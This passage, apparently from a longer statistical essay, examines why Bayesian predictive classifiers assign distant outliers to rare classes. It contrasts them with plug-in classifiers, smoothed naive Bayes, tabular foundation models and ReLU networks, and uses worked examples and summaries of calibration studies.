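The boundary at −4.8 is too close to the data for the power law to describe the common class. With 500 examples, the predictive density looks nearly normal until the distance is comparable to $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22 standard deviations. Moving from −10 to −20 multiplies the odds in favour of the rare class by about $10^{43}$. Much further out, each doubling of the distance multiplies them by about $2^{495}$, or $10^{149}$. The tail-ratio rule gives this limiting rate and guarantees that the common class won't become more probable than the rare class again, but finding the boundary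 requires the full densities.

The regions assigned to rare classes usually look small in plots that show only the space near the training data. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019) gives a synthetic example with classes of 200, 100 and 10 points, in which the class of 10 gets only a small part of the space. The tutorial attributes this to the class's small prior. A small prior also narrows the rare class's region near the data in the 500-against-5 example, where the classifier assigns even the rare class's mean to the common class. A plot of that example that ended at −4 would show the rare class only on the right and miss its region further left.

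### Changing what the classifier assumes about the variance

The boundary at −4.8 depends mostly on how uncertain the classifier is about the rare class's variance. A stronger prior reduces this uncertainty. Suppose the prior adds $m$ virtual examples to each class, all supporting a standard deviation of 1, but gives no information about the means. The two predictive distributions then have $m + 4$ and $m + 499$ degrees of freedom. The table shows where the left boundary falls as $m$ grows, and what happens when both classes share one variance.

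| Assumption about the variance | Left boundary | Far to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, standard prior | −4.8 | rare class, probability tends to 1 |
| Separate, 10 virtual examples | −6.1 | rare class, probability tends to 1 |
| Separate, 100 virtual examples | −10.8 | rare class, probability tends to 1 |
| Separate, 1,000 virtual examples | −23.7 | rare class, probability tends to 1 |
| Shared and known | −33.4 | rare class, probability tends to 1 |
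| Shared, estimated from all 505 examples | −37.3 | rare class, odds level off |
| Plug-in, equal variances | none | common class, probability tends to 1 |

A stronger prior moves the boundary outward but doesn't remove it. In the shared prior used by Gu and colleagues, a single number $n_0$ controls both the scale and the thickness of the tails. A class with $n$ examples gets $n_0 + 2 + n$ degrees of freedom. They found that a fixed value such as $n_0 = 10$ did not work well across datasets, so they use half the average class size, up to a cap. With classes of 500 and five examples, half the average would be about 126. At that value, the rare class's distribution would be much closer to a normal curve but would still have the heavier tail.

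If the variance is shared and known, both predictive distributions are normal, and the Student-t plays no part. The rare class still wins far out because its mean is less certain. Uncertainty about the mean multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/n$, which is 1.2 for the rare class and 1.002 for the common class. For a known variance $\sigma^2$, the log-odds in favour of the rare class contain the term

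$$\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{1}{n_r + 1} - \frac{1}{n_c + 1}\right)$$

which is positive whenever the rare class has fewer examples. In the worked example it equals $0.082x^2$. The rare class's mean is also farther from the input, which contributes $2.5x$ (negative on the left), so the squared term needs until −33.4 to overcome this and the class priors.

Some methods drop the factor $1 + 1/n$. Linderman and colleagues do this to relate a predictive classifier with shared covariance to a popular outlier score, the relative Mahalanobis distance. They assume all classes are large and equal in size, in which case the factor hardly matters. Without it, every class has the same width, and the class whose mean is nearest, as measured using the shared covariance, has the highest density. An input far to the left would then go to the common class.

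If the classes share a variance that the classifier must estimate, the pooled estimate has $500 + 5 - 2 = 503$ degrees of freedom. Both predictive distributions are Student-t with these 503 degrees of freedom, so their tails fall at the same rate. Only their scales differ, and the density ratio tends to

$$\left(\frac{1 + 1/5}{1 + 1/500}\right)^{503/2} \approx 5 \times 10^{19}$$

Dividing by 100 for the class priors leaves odds of about $5 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 in favour of the rare class, which are finite but practically equivalent to certainty. The limiting density ratio can be much smaller when there is less data. With 50 common and five rare examples, it is only about 74. Priors of 100 to 1 would then keep the common class more probable far from the data in both directions, with its probability approaching 57%.

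### Plug-in classifiers with unequal variances

A plug-in classifier that estimates a separate variance for each class assigns outliers to the class with the larger estimate, regardless of how many examples that class has. This happened in the height example. In the 500-against-5 example, raising the rare class's standard deviation to 1.2 makes the rare class also win to the left of −16.7. Lowering it to 0.8 makes the rare class win only between about 3.0 and 13.7, so outliers on both sides go to the common class.

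When the rare class has few examples, where a plug-in classifier assigns outliers depends on which examples happen to be in the sample. If both classes have the same true variance, the sample variance of five rare-class examples falls below it about 59% of the time. The estimate for a common class with 500 examples is close to the true variance, so outliers go to the common class in about 59% of samples and to the rare class in the rest. Dividing the sum of squares by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, raises the common class's share to about 71%.

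Bilson and colleagues give an example of the variance effect on real data. They classified satellite pixels from a 20 km square in Scotland as forest, cropland, grassland or settlement, using reflectance in ten spectral bands. Cropland had the largest variance, partly because on 1 June some fields are bare soil and others are full of crops. The plug-in classifier predicted cropland too often, mostly for pixels that were actually forest.

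Their predictive classifier and the plug-in classifier made almost identical predictions when trained on 10% of the 189,142 pixels, as expected for large classes. When trained on only 0.1%, the plug-in classifier had too few settlement pixels to invert their covariance matrix, but the predictive classifier still worked. The test pixels all belonged to one of the four classes, so the experiment shows how a wide class captures ordinary inputs but gives no direct evidence about outliers.

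### Benefits near the data, and a risk farther out

The heavy tail is useful when every input belongs to a known class. Minka compared predictive and plug-in classifiers on simulated pairs of normally distributed classes, drawing 50,000 test inputs from each pair. The maximum-likelihood classifier's error rate was above the lowest possible rate, and he measured how much of that gap each alternative closed. The predictive classifier closed the most, and its advantage was larger when one class had twice as many examples as the other.

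Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, found a similar benefit for voice recordings. Their system scores each pair of recordings by how similar the voices are. A court needs to know how much more probable that score is if the recordings come from the same speaker than if they come from different speakers. To estimate this ratio, they fitted one distribution to scores from same-speaker pairs and another to scores from different-speaker pairs. With three recordings per speaker, three speakers gave nine same-speaker scores and 27 different-speaker scores, and ten speakers gave 30 and 405.

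The predictive version made clearly fewer errors than the plug-in version with three speakers, but the difference disappeared with ten. Brümmer and Swart concluded that the plug-in method is overconfident when data are scarce and that the Bayesian method moderates its confidence. This holds for the scores that most affect their averages, but the tail-ratio rule implies the opposite for extreme scores. Same-speaker pairs are the rare class here, so a low enough score would count as strong evidence that the speakers are the same.

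Suppose the nine same-speaker scores have a mean of 3, the 27 different-speaker scores have a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Under the standard prior, scores below about −5.4 favour the same speaker. At −10, the ratio is about 1,600 to 1 in favour of the same speaker. A faulty recording could plausibly produce such a score. Average error rates on ordinary recordings would hardly reveal the problem.

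The error can also feed back into the classifier if it trains on its own answers. Gu and colleagues update a class after each decision, although their classifier can also open a new class, whose tail is even heavier. Without that option, an input at −10 in the 500-against-5 example would become the rare class's sixth example. The class's mean would fall from 3 to 0.83 and its standard deviation would rise from 1 to 5.4. If the priors stay at 100 to 1, the left boundary moves from −4.8 to −3.7, so the classifier now assigns outliers closer to the data to the rare class. The rare class's probability at 3, where its original examples were centred, falls from 43% to about 12%. If the common class had received the same input, its standard deviation would have risen only to 1.09.

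### Unseen words in naive Bayes

A similar effect occurs when the features are word counts and there is no bell curve at all. Multinomial naive Bayes is a generative text classifier that treats a document as a series of independent words and multiplies their probabilities in each class. Many versions estimate these probabilities with add-one smoothing. Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003), in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*, give the estimate for word $i$ in class $c$ as

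$$\hat{\theta}_{ci} = \frac{N_{ci} + 1}{N_c + V}$$

where $N_{ci}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the class's training text, $N_c$ is the total number of words in that text, and $V$ is the number of different words in the vocabulary. The added one works as a virtual occurrence of every word. It comes from a Dirichlet prior, the conjugate prior for word probabilities, so the estimate is also the posterior predictive probability that the next word is $i$.

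A word that never occurred in a class's training text has a probability of $1/(N_c + V)$ in that class. Suppose the vocabulary has $V = 50{,}000$ words, and the training text has $N_c = 10$ million words for the common class and 100,000 for the rare class. A word unseen in both classes has a probability of 1 in 10,050,000 in the common class and 1 in 150,000 in the rare class, so each occurrence favours the rare class by 67 to 1.

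These factors multiply. With class priors of 100 to 1 against the rare class, one unseen word gives it a probability of about 40%, two raise that to 98%, and three to 99.97%. Twenty unseen words would give odds of about $10^{34}$ to 1 in its favor. The odds grow exponentially with the number of unseen words, whereas for normal classes they grow as a power of distance.

More smoothing weakens the effect. If every word gets $\alpha$ virtual occurrences instead of one, the probability of an unseen word is $\alpha/(N_c + \alpha V)$. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois use the same formula with $V + 1$ to make room for words outside the vocabulary. With $\alpha = 10$, the factor per unseen word falls from 67 to 17.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it rises to 99.5, close to the ratio of 100 between the lengths of the two training texts.

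Words that occur only in the common class's training text can also count in favour of the rare class. With add-one smoothing, this happens to any such word that occurs up to 65 times among the common class's 10 million words. Those that occur more often count in favour of the common class, as the table shows.

| Word | Count, common class | Count, rare class | Effect of one occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
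| Unseen in both classes | 0 | 0 | 67 to 1 for the rare class |
| Seen only in the common class | 20 | 0 | 3.2 to 1 for the rare class |
| Equally frequent, 20 per million | 200 | 2 | no effect |
| Equally frequent, 1 per thousand | 10,000 | 100 | 1.5 to 1 for the common class |

Smoothing pulls every estimate towards $1/V$, which is 20 per million here. The pull is stronger in the rare class because the 50,000 virtual words are a third of that class's total. Smoothing therefore lowers the rare-class probability of words more frequent than 20 per million and raises it for less frequent words. A hundred words like those in the last row would favour the common class by about $10^{17}$ to 1, although they are equally frequent in both training texts. The same classifier can therefore assign ordinary text to the common class and strange text to the rare class.

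### The bias that Rennie and colleagues found

Rennie and colleagues describe an opposite bias, against classes with little training data. A naive Bayes classifier adds the logarithms of estimated word probabilities, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate is on average lower than the logarithm of its mean. Estimates from less data are noisier, so the rare class's words get lower weights. When Rennie and colleagues increased the training data from 10 to 1,000 documents per class, the weights of 18 highly informative words rose and their ranking changed. These words are typical of particular classes, so the result applies to recognisable documents.

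An example with two coins illustrates the bias. The first lands heads 25% of the time and the second 20%, but the classifier sees one toss of the first and two of the second. It estimates each coin's rate of heads without smoothing and assigns a new head to the coin with the higher estimate. The second coin has the higher estimate 27% of the time and the first 24%, with ties in the remaining cases, so the classifier picks the wrong coin more often than the right one. The direction of the bias depends on the input, because the classifier more often assigns a new tail to the first coin, which is also wrong.

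The unseen-word effect and the bias in Rennie and colleagues' paper are therefore compatible. Less training data lowers the weights of the words that identify a class, which makes ordinary members of the rare class more likely to be misclassified. With add-one smoothing, it also raises the probability of words that don't appear in the class's training data, which makes outliers more likely to be assigned to the rare class.

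One of their experiments does show a strong preference for a rare class. In a collection of Reuters news stories, about one in 230 covered barley. Label counts implied a correction of −5.43 to the log-odds for "barley", but a correction of −94.6 gave the lowest error rate they found. They attributed the preference to dependent words, which naive Bayes counts as separate pieces of evidence. With the very light smoothing they used ($\alpha = 10^{-4}$), words unseen in both classes would also have favoured "barley", and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

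Their remedy, complement naive Bayes, estimates word probabilities for each class from all the other classes, then picks the class whose complement fits the document worst. With two classes, this changes nothing, because each class is the other's complement. With many classes, the complements are similar in size. If ten common classes have 10 million words each and one rare class has 100,000, an unseen word favours the rare class over a common one by only 1.11 to 1, instead of 67 to 1. But over 100 unseen words, these odds still multiply to about 33,000 to 1.

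Combined with weight normalisation, the method raised accuracy from 58.2% to 88.9% on a collection of company web pages with uneven classes. On 20 Newsgroups, where the classes are even, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 85.7%. The test documents belonged to known classes, so these gains don't show how the method handles outliers. Better smoothing might also have produced part of the improvement, since Rennie and colleagues report that tuning it brought ordinary naive Bayes close to another group's 84.8% on the web pages.

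Frank and Bouckaert (2006), in *Naïve Bayes for text classification with unbalanced classes*, correct for unequal class sizes by adjusting the prior on the words. They found that this can significantly improve the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks members of a class above non-members. *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019) describes the correction as dividing each word count by the class's total and multiplying by a constant, so that every class has the same total before smoothing. If that total is $T$, an unseen word has probability $1/(T + V)$ in every class, so it no longer affects the label. The same is true of words that are equally frequent in both training texts. The label then depends on the class priors and on words whose frequencies differ between the classes, so if a document contains only unseen words, its class probabilities equal the class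 priors.

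## Is the confident answer miscalibrated?

A classifier is calibrated or miscalibrated only relative to some population of inputs. In the 500-against-5 example, the predictive classifier gives the rare class a probability of 99.6% at −6, nine standard deviations from that class's mean. If every input comes from the model that the classifier assumes, this figure is calibrated. Each way this defence can fail produces a different error.

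### Why the answer is right if the model is

Suppose a simulation generates data exactly as a predictive classifier assumes. It draws a mean and a variance for each class from the prior, and then draws the training examples $D$ from the resulting normal curves. It picks a class $y$ for a new input according to the class priors, and draws the input $x$ from that class. Together these steps define a joint distribution of old and new data. Sheikh and Coolen start from this distribution and write the class probability as

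$$P(y \mid x, D) = \frac{p(x, y, D)}{\sum_k p(x, k, D)}$$

The classifier averages over the unknown means and variances, so its output is an ordinary conditional probability. It computes how often each class occurs among runs of the simulation that share the same training data and the same new input.

Calibration follows in one step. Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the rare class $r$, and collect all the runs in which $q$ equals some value $v$, whatever the training data and the input were. In these runs,

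$$P(y = r \mid q = v) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y = r \mid x, D) \mid q = v\right] = v$$

so the rare class is correct in exactly a share $v$ of them. The same argument works for any group of runs that someone selects by looking only at $x$ and $D$, such as those with an input more than ten standard deviations from every class. The probabilities are therefore right in the tails too.

Suppose we keep only the runs whose training data match the 500-against-5 example and draw a billion new inputs across them. About 5,900 members of the rare class and two members of the common class will lie below −6. The rare class supplies only one input in 101, but it supplies nearly all of these extreme inputs because its true standard deviation is far above the estimate of 1 in some runs. When a member of the rare class lands at −6, there is an even chance that the true standard deviation is above 4. An extreme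 input is more likely to come from the class whose spread is poorly known, so the classifier is right to favor that class.

This guarantee is an average over many possible pairs of classes, and a user has only one pair. If both true standard deviations are 1 and the means are 0 for the common class and 3 for the rare class, the correct odds at −6 are about $6 \times 10^{11}$ to 1 in favour of the common class, so the classifier's answer is badly wrong. The error hardly affects the average, because only about one in a billion members of the common class falls below −6. In the runs where inputs below −6 are less unusual, the rare class has a large standard deviation and the classifier's answer is right.

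The argument also needs a prior that can be sampled. The standard non-informative prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of the standard deviation, so it cannot be sampled, and the figures above only approximate those from a very weak but proper prior.

*Statistical uncertainties in posterior probabilities* (Ambergen, 1993) lists what a class probability depends on: the definitions and number of the classes, the chosen features, their densities in each class, the input's measurements and the class priors. Any of these can be wrong, and Ambergen assumes throughout that the classes are exhaustive.

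### Inputs from no known class

Suppose one input in 10,000 in the 500-against-5 example is an outlier from another source, and the rest follow the model. The outliers are spread evenly between −50 and 50. The table compares the classifier's probability for the rare class with the share of inputs at each point that actually belong to it.

| Input | Classifier's probability | Actual share from the rare class |
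|---|---|---|
| −5 | 69% | 59% |
| −6 | 99.6% | 71% |
| −10 | over 99.9999% | 30% |
| −20 | over 99.9999% | 2.5% |

From −6 outwards, the classifier's probability for the rare class keeps rising towards 100%, while the share of points that actually belong to that class falls to 2.5% at −20. At −20, the rare class's density is so low that even very infrequent outliers outnumber its members. The classifier's probability stays high there because the common class's density is even lower.

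Ordinary calibration tests would miss the problem. A test set of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no outliers, and even in a much larger test set, outliers at this rate could raise the expected calibration error by at most about 0.0001. More training examples wouldn't solve the problem either, because they only add information about the known classes, not the source of the outliers.

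### Tails, priors and class frequencies

If the true tails aren't normal, the classifier can mislabel extreme members of the common class as rare. Suppose 99% of the common class has a standard deviation of 0.9, and the remaining 1% has a standard deviation of 4.45, perhaps because an instrument occasionally misreads. The overall standard deviation is still 1, but about one common-class member in 700 lies to the left of −4.8, where the classifier switches to the rare class. These members would outnumber the rare class's own members there by more than 100 to 1, so nearly every answer in that region would be wrong. About half of all training sets of 500 would contain no example that far left, so the problem could easily go unnoticed.

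A prior that doesn't suit the rare class can cause errors near the data as well as far away. Suppose the prior adds ten virtual examples to the variance estimate of each class. If they have a standard deviation of 1, which is the true value, the classifier gives the rare class a probability of 44% at its own mean and assigns inputs to the left of −6.1 to it. If they have a standard deviation of 3, the probability falls to 15% and the boundary moves to −4.5. The estimated spread of the rare class is then too wide, so the classifier gives the class too low a probability near its mean and assigns too many distant inputs to it. The estimate for the common class hardly changes, because ten virtual examples have little effect when added to 500 real ones.

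A prior that is too narrow has the opposite effect. When the prior consists of 1,000 virtual examples with a standard deviation of 1, the classifier assigns an input at −6 to the common class with near certainty. But if the rare class's true standard deviation is 3, that input is almost certainly an extreme member of the rare class.

A change in class frequencies between training and use is the easiest problem to correct, because it only adds a constant to the log-odds. If the ratio in use is 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, the correct probability of the rare class at its own mean is 88%, not 43%. At −10, the odds were already about $7 \times 10^{13}$ to 1, so multiplying them by ten makes no practical difference. Wrong frequencies therefore do the most harm where the classes overlap, and correcting them can't fix overconfidence far from the data.

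### The dispute over plug-in and predictive classifiers

In the 1970s statisticians argued about whether averaging over uncertainty was worth the trouble compared with the plug-in method, which they called "estimative". The two methods could give a doctor very different odds of a disease from the same patient records. *A Critical Comparison of Two Methods of Statistical Discrimination* (Aitchison, Habbema and Kay, 1977) used a simulation to find out which odds were more realistic.

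Gray (1990), in *Smoothing and Ordering in Discriminant Analysis*, summarises a simulation that compared plug-in and predictive methods on small and moderate training samples from two normal classes. The number of features varied, and the classes' covariance matrices were equal in some cases and unequal in others. The true densities were known, so each method was scored by the average absolute gap between its log-odds and the true log-odds. The plug-in method with separate covariance matrices did by far the worst, even when the matrices differed. The predictive method that made the right assumption about the matrices did best, by an especially large margin when they were equal. The plug-in methods tended to give log-odds that were too extreme, while the predictive methods tended to give much more moderate ones.

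Moran and Murphy (1979) replied in *A Closer Look at Two Alternative Methods of Statistical Discrimination* that this comparison was unfair to the plug-in method. The plug-in method's exaggeration is a known bias, and applying the standard correction made the two methods' results more comparable. They also found that the methods misclassified similar numbers of test cases.

One of the pair later worked out the biases in a doctoral thesis. Murphy (1981), in *On classical and other methods of discriminant analysis and estimation of log-odds*, considers two normal classes with $n$ examples each, $d$ features and a shared covariance matrix that the classifier must estimate. On average, plug-in log-odds exceed the true log-odds by the fraction

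$$\frac{d+1}{2n-d-3}$$

The excess comes from inverting the estimated covariance matrix, because the inverse of a noisy estimate is too large on average. With 12 examples per class and 16 features, the excess is 17/5, or 340%, of the true log-odds. True log-odds of 2 (a class probability of 88%) then become 8.8 on average, which corresponds to 99.98%. Multiplying the plug-in log-odds by $(2n-d-3)/(2n-2)$, here 5/22, removes the bias.

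The table gives the mean squared error of the log-odds for 12 examples per class, when the classes overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would be wrong 30% of the time.

| Features | Average excess, plug-in | Error, plug-in | Error, corrected plug-in | Error, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 29% | 2.52 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 69% | 10.78 | 3.53 | 2.46 |
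| 16 | 340% | 447.10 | 22.26 | 9.45 |

With four or more features, the correction removes most of the plug-in method's disadvantage, as Moran and Murphy had argued. With 16 features, the predictive method still has less than half the corrected method's error. The predictive method's figures come from a simulation that was off by up to about 40% from the known values for the other two methods, so the small difference between the predictive and corrected methods at four features means little. With 48 examples per class and 16 features, the errors are 1.72 for the plug-in method, 1.11 for the corrected method and 1.04 for the predictive method, so the choice of method hardly matters.

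In this setting, all three methods give each input the same label and differ only in confidence, because the classes have equal numbers of examples and share a covariance matrix. The predictive method understates the log-odds most when the evidence is strongest, and its bias is small when the log-odds are near zero. For well-separated classes with 12 examples each, it understates true log-odds of 10.8 by about 31%, which reduces odds of 50,000 to 1 to roughly 1,750 to 1.

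By 1986 Murphy and Moran had come to favor the predictive method for estimating log-odds when the classes share a covariance matrix. Gray reports that they concluded nobody should use the uncorrected plug-in method for this purpose, and that the predictive method was still better than the corrected plug-in method, especially when there are many features relative to the sample size.

A correction that works for log-odds may not work for class probabilities. Ambergen proves that no unbiased estimator of a class probability exists for normally distributed classes. In *Interval estimates for posterior probabilities in a multivariate normal classification model*, Ambergen and Schaafsma (1983) simulated 500 combinations of classes and inputs, with 1,000 training sets for each. On average, the uncorrected maximum-likelihood method estimated the class probability with less bias and squared error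 than three bias-corrected alternatives. However, the comparison covered only the probability of the class each input came from, where exaggerated confidence tends to help.

With 15 examples in each of four classes and four features, the 95% confidence intervals for these probabilities contained the true probability only about 84% of the time. With eight features, the figure was between 73% and 76%, depending on where the class means lay. A plug-in classifier can therefore understate the margin of error in its probabilities as well as assign too high a probability to a class.

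### Unequal classes and unequal spreads

Murphy's thesis also covers classes of eight and 40 examples, where both methods are biased against the rare class near the data. With 16 features, a known shared covariance matrix and heavily overlapping classes, the log-odds for members of the rare class are too low by an average of 0.80 with the plug-in method and 0.76 with the predictive method. In simulations with an estimated covariance matrix, both methods misclassified considerably more members of the rare class than of the common class.

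For the predictive method, nearly all of this bias comes from the factor $1 + 1/n$, which widens the rare class's curve to allow for uncertainty in its mean. A wider curve is lower in the middle, where the class's typical members lie, and with 16 features this loss of height multiplies the rare class's odds by about 0.47. The same widening causes the method to assign outliers far from the data to the rare class.

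Murphy proposes dropping the constant that represents the loss of height, which cuts the average bias for members of the rare class from −0.76 to −0.01. This is a clear improvement for its intended purpose, but it also doubles the rare class's odds at every distance, which slightly enlarges the region where the classifier assigns outliers to the rare class.

The predictive method is no longer clearly better when the classes have different spreads. Murphy simulated two classes with 24 examples each, one with twice the variance of the other. With 15 features and heavy overlap, the true log-odds for members of the wider class averaged 3.13. The plug-in method overstated this average by 608%, and the predictive method understated it by 72%. The predictive method usually had a smaller squared error than the corrected plug-in method, but in such cases it misclassified substantially more members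 of the narrower class. Murphy preferred the corrected plug-in method here.

That preference does not protect against outliers. The corrected method still assigns them to the class with the larger estimated spread, as does any plug-in classifier with separate variances. None of these simulations could have revealed the problem, because every test input came from one of the two classes. When Murphy examined "high" log-odds separately, he set them at the 95th percentile for members of a class, which is still well inside the data.

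### Classifiers that learn their prior

Newer methods for small training sets often address the problem of a badly chosen spread by learning a prior from many other tasks. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2021) do this for image classes with MetaQDA, in *Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition*. MetaQDA starts from features that an existing network extracts from the images, and uses the normal-inverse-Wishart prior with the same settings for all classes.

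MetaQDA trains on many small practice tasks. In each, it builds a classifier from a few labelled images per class and computes the density each class assigns to other images from that class. It then adjusts the prior to raise those densities. Because the prior is conjugate, every step has an exact formula. One version uses the most probable mean and covariance matrix for each class, while a fully Bayesian version averages over the possible means and covariance matrices, which gives a Student-t distribution. Zhang and colleagues report significantly better calibration than with standard classifiers, and credit the Bayesian formulation.

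Every class in a practice task has the same number of examples, so all the Student-t distributions have the same degrees of freedom. The benchmark therefore lacks the difference in tails that causes classifiers to assign outliers to rare classes. With five examples of one class and 500 of another, the classifier would again assign points far from the data to the rare class.

Tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained on millions of simulated data tables, take the idea of a learned prior much further. The network takes a new table of labelled examples as a prompt and returns class probabilities for new rows without further fitting. The simulated tables serve as the prior. By the joint-distribution argument, a network that learned them perfectly would be calibrated over such tables, but real tables may differ from them.

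Some results show good calibration when classes are equal in size. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applies one of these models, TabPFN, to embeddings of images, text and audio, and uses 100 examples per class as its representative setting. Across all the experiments, TabPFN had the best average rank of the methods tested on expected calibration error (2.93) and on log-loss (2.12), a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Logistic regression was slightly more accurate. Temperature scaling reduced the other methods' calibration error to TabPFN's level, but TabPFN still had better log-loss.

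*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) found that TabPFN was well calibrated when the labelled examples were balanced, but became increasingly biased towards the common class as they became less balanced. The paper proposes moving the decision threshold, which can change the predicted class but doesn't change the probabilities.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) reports the most informative test so far. Ebrahim simulated patients whose true risks he knew, so he could compare predictions with those risks instead of with noisy outcomes. The 48 core scenarios combined four relationships between features and risk, training sets of 200 to 3,000 patients, and event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%. He compared three foundation models with FLIC, a form of logistic regression designed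 to stay stable when events are few. His main measure was roughly the average absolute gap between predicted and true risk.

The foundation models' clearest advantage came with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six examples of the rare class. In the simplest such scenario, FLIC had an average error of 0.019, and the true log-odds varied only about half as much as its predicted log-odds. TabPFN-3.5's error was 0.005 to 0.008 lower than FLIC's in the four scenarios of this size and event rate. In most other scenarios, the two were equivalent within Ebrahim's preregistered margin.

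Even with 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and a third model, Mitra-v2, each predicted risks close to the truth in average level and spread for only 35% to 50% of training sets. Another model, TabICLv2, did so for only 1% to 3%. Its average predicted risk was more than a fifth too low, so it was biased against the rare class. Part of the cause appears to be a built-in temperature setting that makes its predictions more extreme. When Ebrahim neutralised this setting at a 10% event rate, the model's error with 3,000 patients fell by about half. TabPFN-3.5 showed no such bias with 1,000 or more patients, so an unbalanced training set doesn't by itself force a foundation model to underestimate the rare class.

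In four real clinical datasets, no model stayed well calibrated when the event rate changed between populations. Refitting the predictions on 500 local patients largely corrected this, as expected if most of the error was a constant shift in the log-odds. Refitting on much smaller local samples could increase the error. In one simulated scenario, refitting on 100 patients raised TabPFN-3.5's error from 0.015 to 0.035.

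A user may not notice errors of this size. The widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed events in ten risk groups, detected an average error of 0.01 only 35% of the time in Ebrahim's simulations. Even that was for patients from the population the models were meant for, where outcomes were available to compare with the predictions.

### How caution turns into reversal

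When classes are unequal in size, the same adjustment makes averaging helpful near the data and dangerous far from it. In the 500-against-5 example, a plug-in classifier with equal variances gives odds of 3.6 million to 1 against the rare class for an input at −2. The predictive classifier gives odds of about 1,500 to 1. Both choose the common class, but the lower figure is much easier to defend with only five examples of the rare class.

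As the input moves left, the plug-in odds against the rare class keep growing, while the predictive odds reach a maximum, shrink and reverse at −4.8. The same calculation that gives moderate odds for the common class gives near certainty for the rare class farther left. That certainty is justified if the model is right and the input is an extreme member of one of the two classes. For an outlier that belongs to neither, both classifiers are wrong, and averaging only changes which class is assigned high probability.

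## Do neural networks assign outliers to common classes or to rare ones?

A predictive classifier assigns outliers to the rare class because that class's Student-t density has the heaviest tail. A neural network with a softmax output has no class densities, and so no tails, which means the number of training examples in a class doesn't determine which class the network chooses far from the data. The available evidence suggests that ordinary training on skewed data makes a network more likely to assign outliers to common classes. Corrections meant to help rare classes can reverse this, and can lead the network to assign almost all outliers of some kinds to rare classes.

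### Which class wins far from the data

The last layer of such a network gives each class $k$ a score

$$f_k(x) = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features that the earlier layers compute from the input, $w_k$ is the weight vector of the class, and $b_k$ is a constant. Softmax turns the scores into class probabilities, and the log-odds of class $a$ against class $b$ are simply the difference between their scores:

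$$f_a(x) - f_b(x) = (w_a - w_b)^\top \phi(x) + b_a - b_b$$

In logistic regression, the simplest case, $\phi(x)$ is the input itself, so the log-odds change at a constant rate along any straight line. The class whose score rises fastest in a given direction eventually has the highest score, and its probability tends to one. The constants only affect how soon this happens. If one class's score rises faster than another's by 0.5 per unit of distance, it makes up a 100-to-1 disadvantage in 9.2 units.

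For the 500-against-5 example, an ideal logistic regression would fit the same line as the plug-in classifier with equal variances, $3x - 4.5 - \log 100$, so it would assign outliers on the left to the common class.

Most neural networks can bend this line. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that bending does not prevent extreme confidence. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a linear function plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward along a ray, which must eventually enter one region and stay there. From then on the scores are

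$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ belong to that region. The class with the largest entry in $Vx$ wins, and its probability tends to one as $\alpha$ grows. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical rows in $V$. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

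The theorem doesn't identify the winning class, and the training data may not determine it either. Suppose we add one ReLU unit to the logistic regression above, so that the log-odds in favour of the rare class become

$$3x - 4.5 - \log 100 + c \max(0,\, -x-3)$$

The new unit is active only to the left of −3, where we expect fewer than one of the 500 common examples. With $c = 0$, the network assigns every input on the left to the common class. With $c = 5$, the log-odds start to rise again as the input moves left of −3. They cross zero at about −12 and reach 15.9 at −20, where the probability of the rare class is nearly 1. Both versions fit the training data almost equally well, because both give the common class a probability of nearly 1 for any common example at −3 or −4. Which version training produces depends on the random starting weights, the training algorithm and any penalty on large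 weights.

Temperature scaling can't remove this confidence. Dividing all scores by a constant $T$ also divides their slopes by $T$, so the network reaches the same confidence roughly $T$ times as far out. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* starts from the same linear behaviour along a ray and adds a class whose score eventually dominates the others.

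Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which build each score from bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from every example, these functions are all close to zero, so if the scores include no added constants, each of $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. If we add a constant to each score, the probabilities there depend only on the constants. Constants that match the class frequencies would give an outlier those frequencies as its probabilities, so the most common class would win with modest confidence.

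The ReLU theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so an unusual image may never get far enough out for the slopes to dominate. For images, we therefore need to look at what trained networks do.

### Larger weights for common classes

The score of a class depends on the length of its weight vector, the length of the feature vector and the angle $\theta_k$ between them:

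$$f_k(x) = \|w_k\| \, \|\phi(x)\| \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

If an outlier's feature vector makes the same acute angle with two classes' weight vectors, the class with the longer weight vector gets the higher score, ignoring the constant terms.

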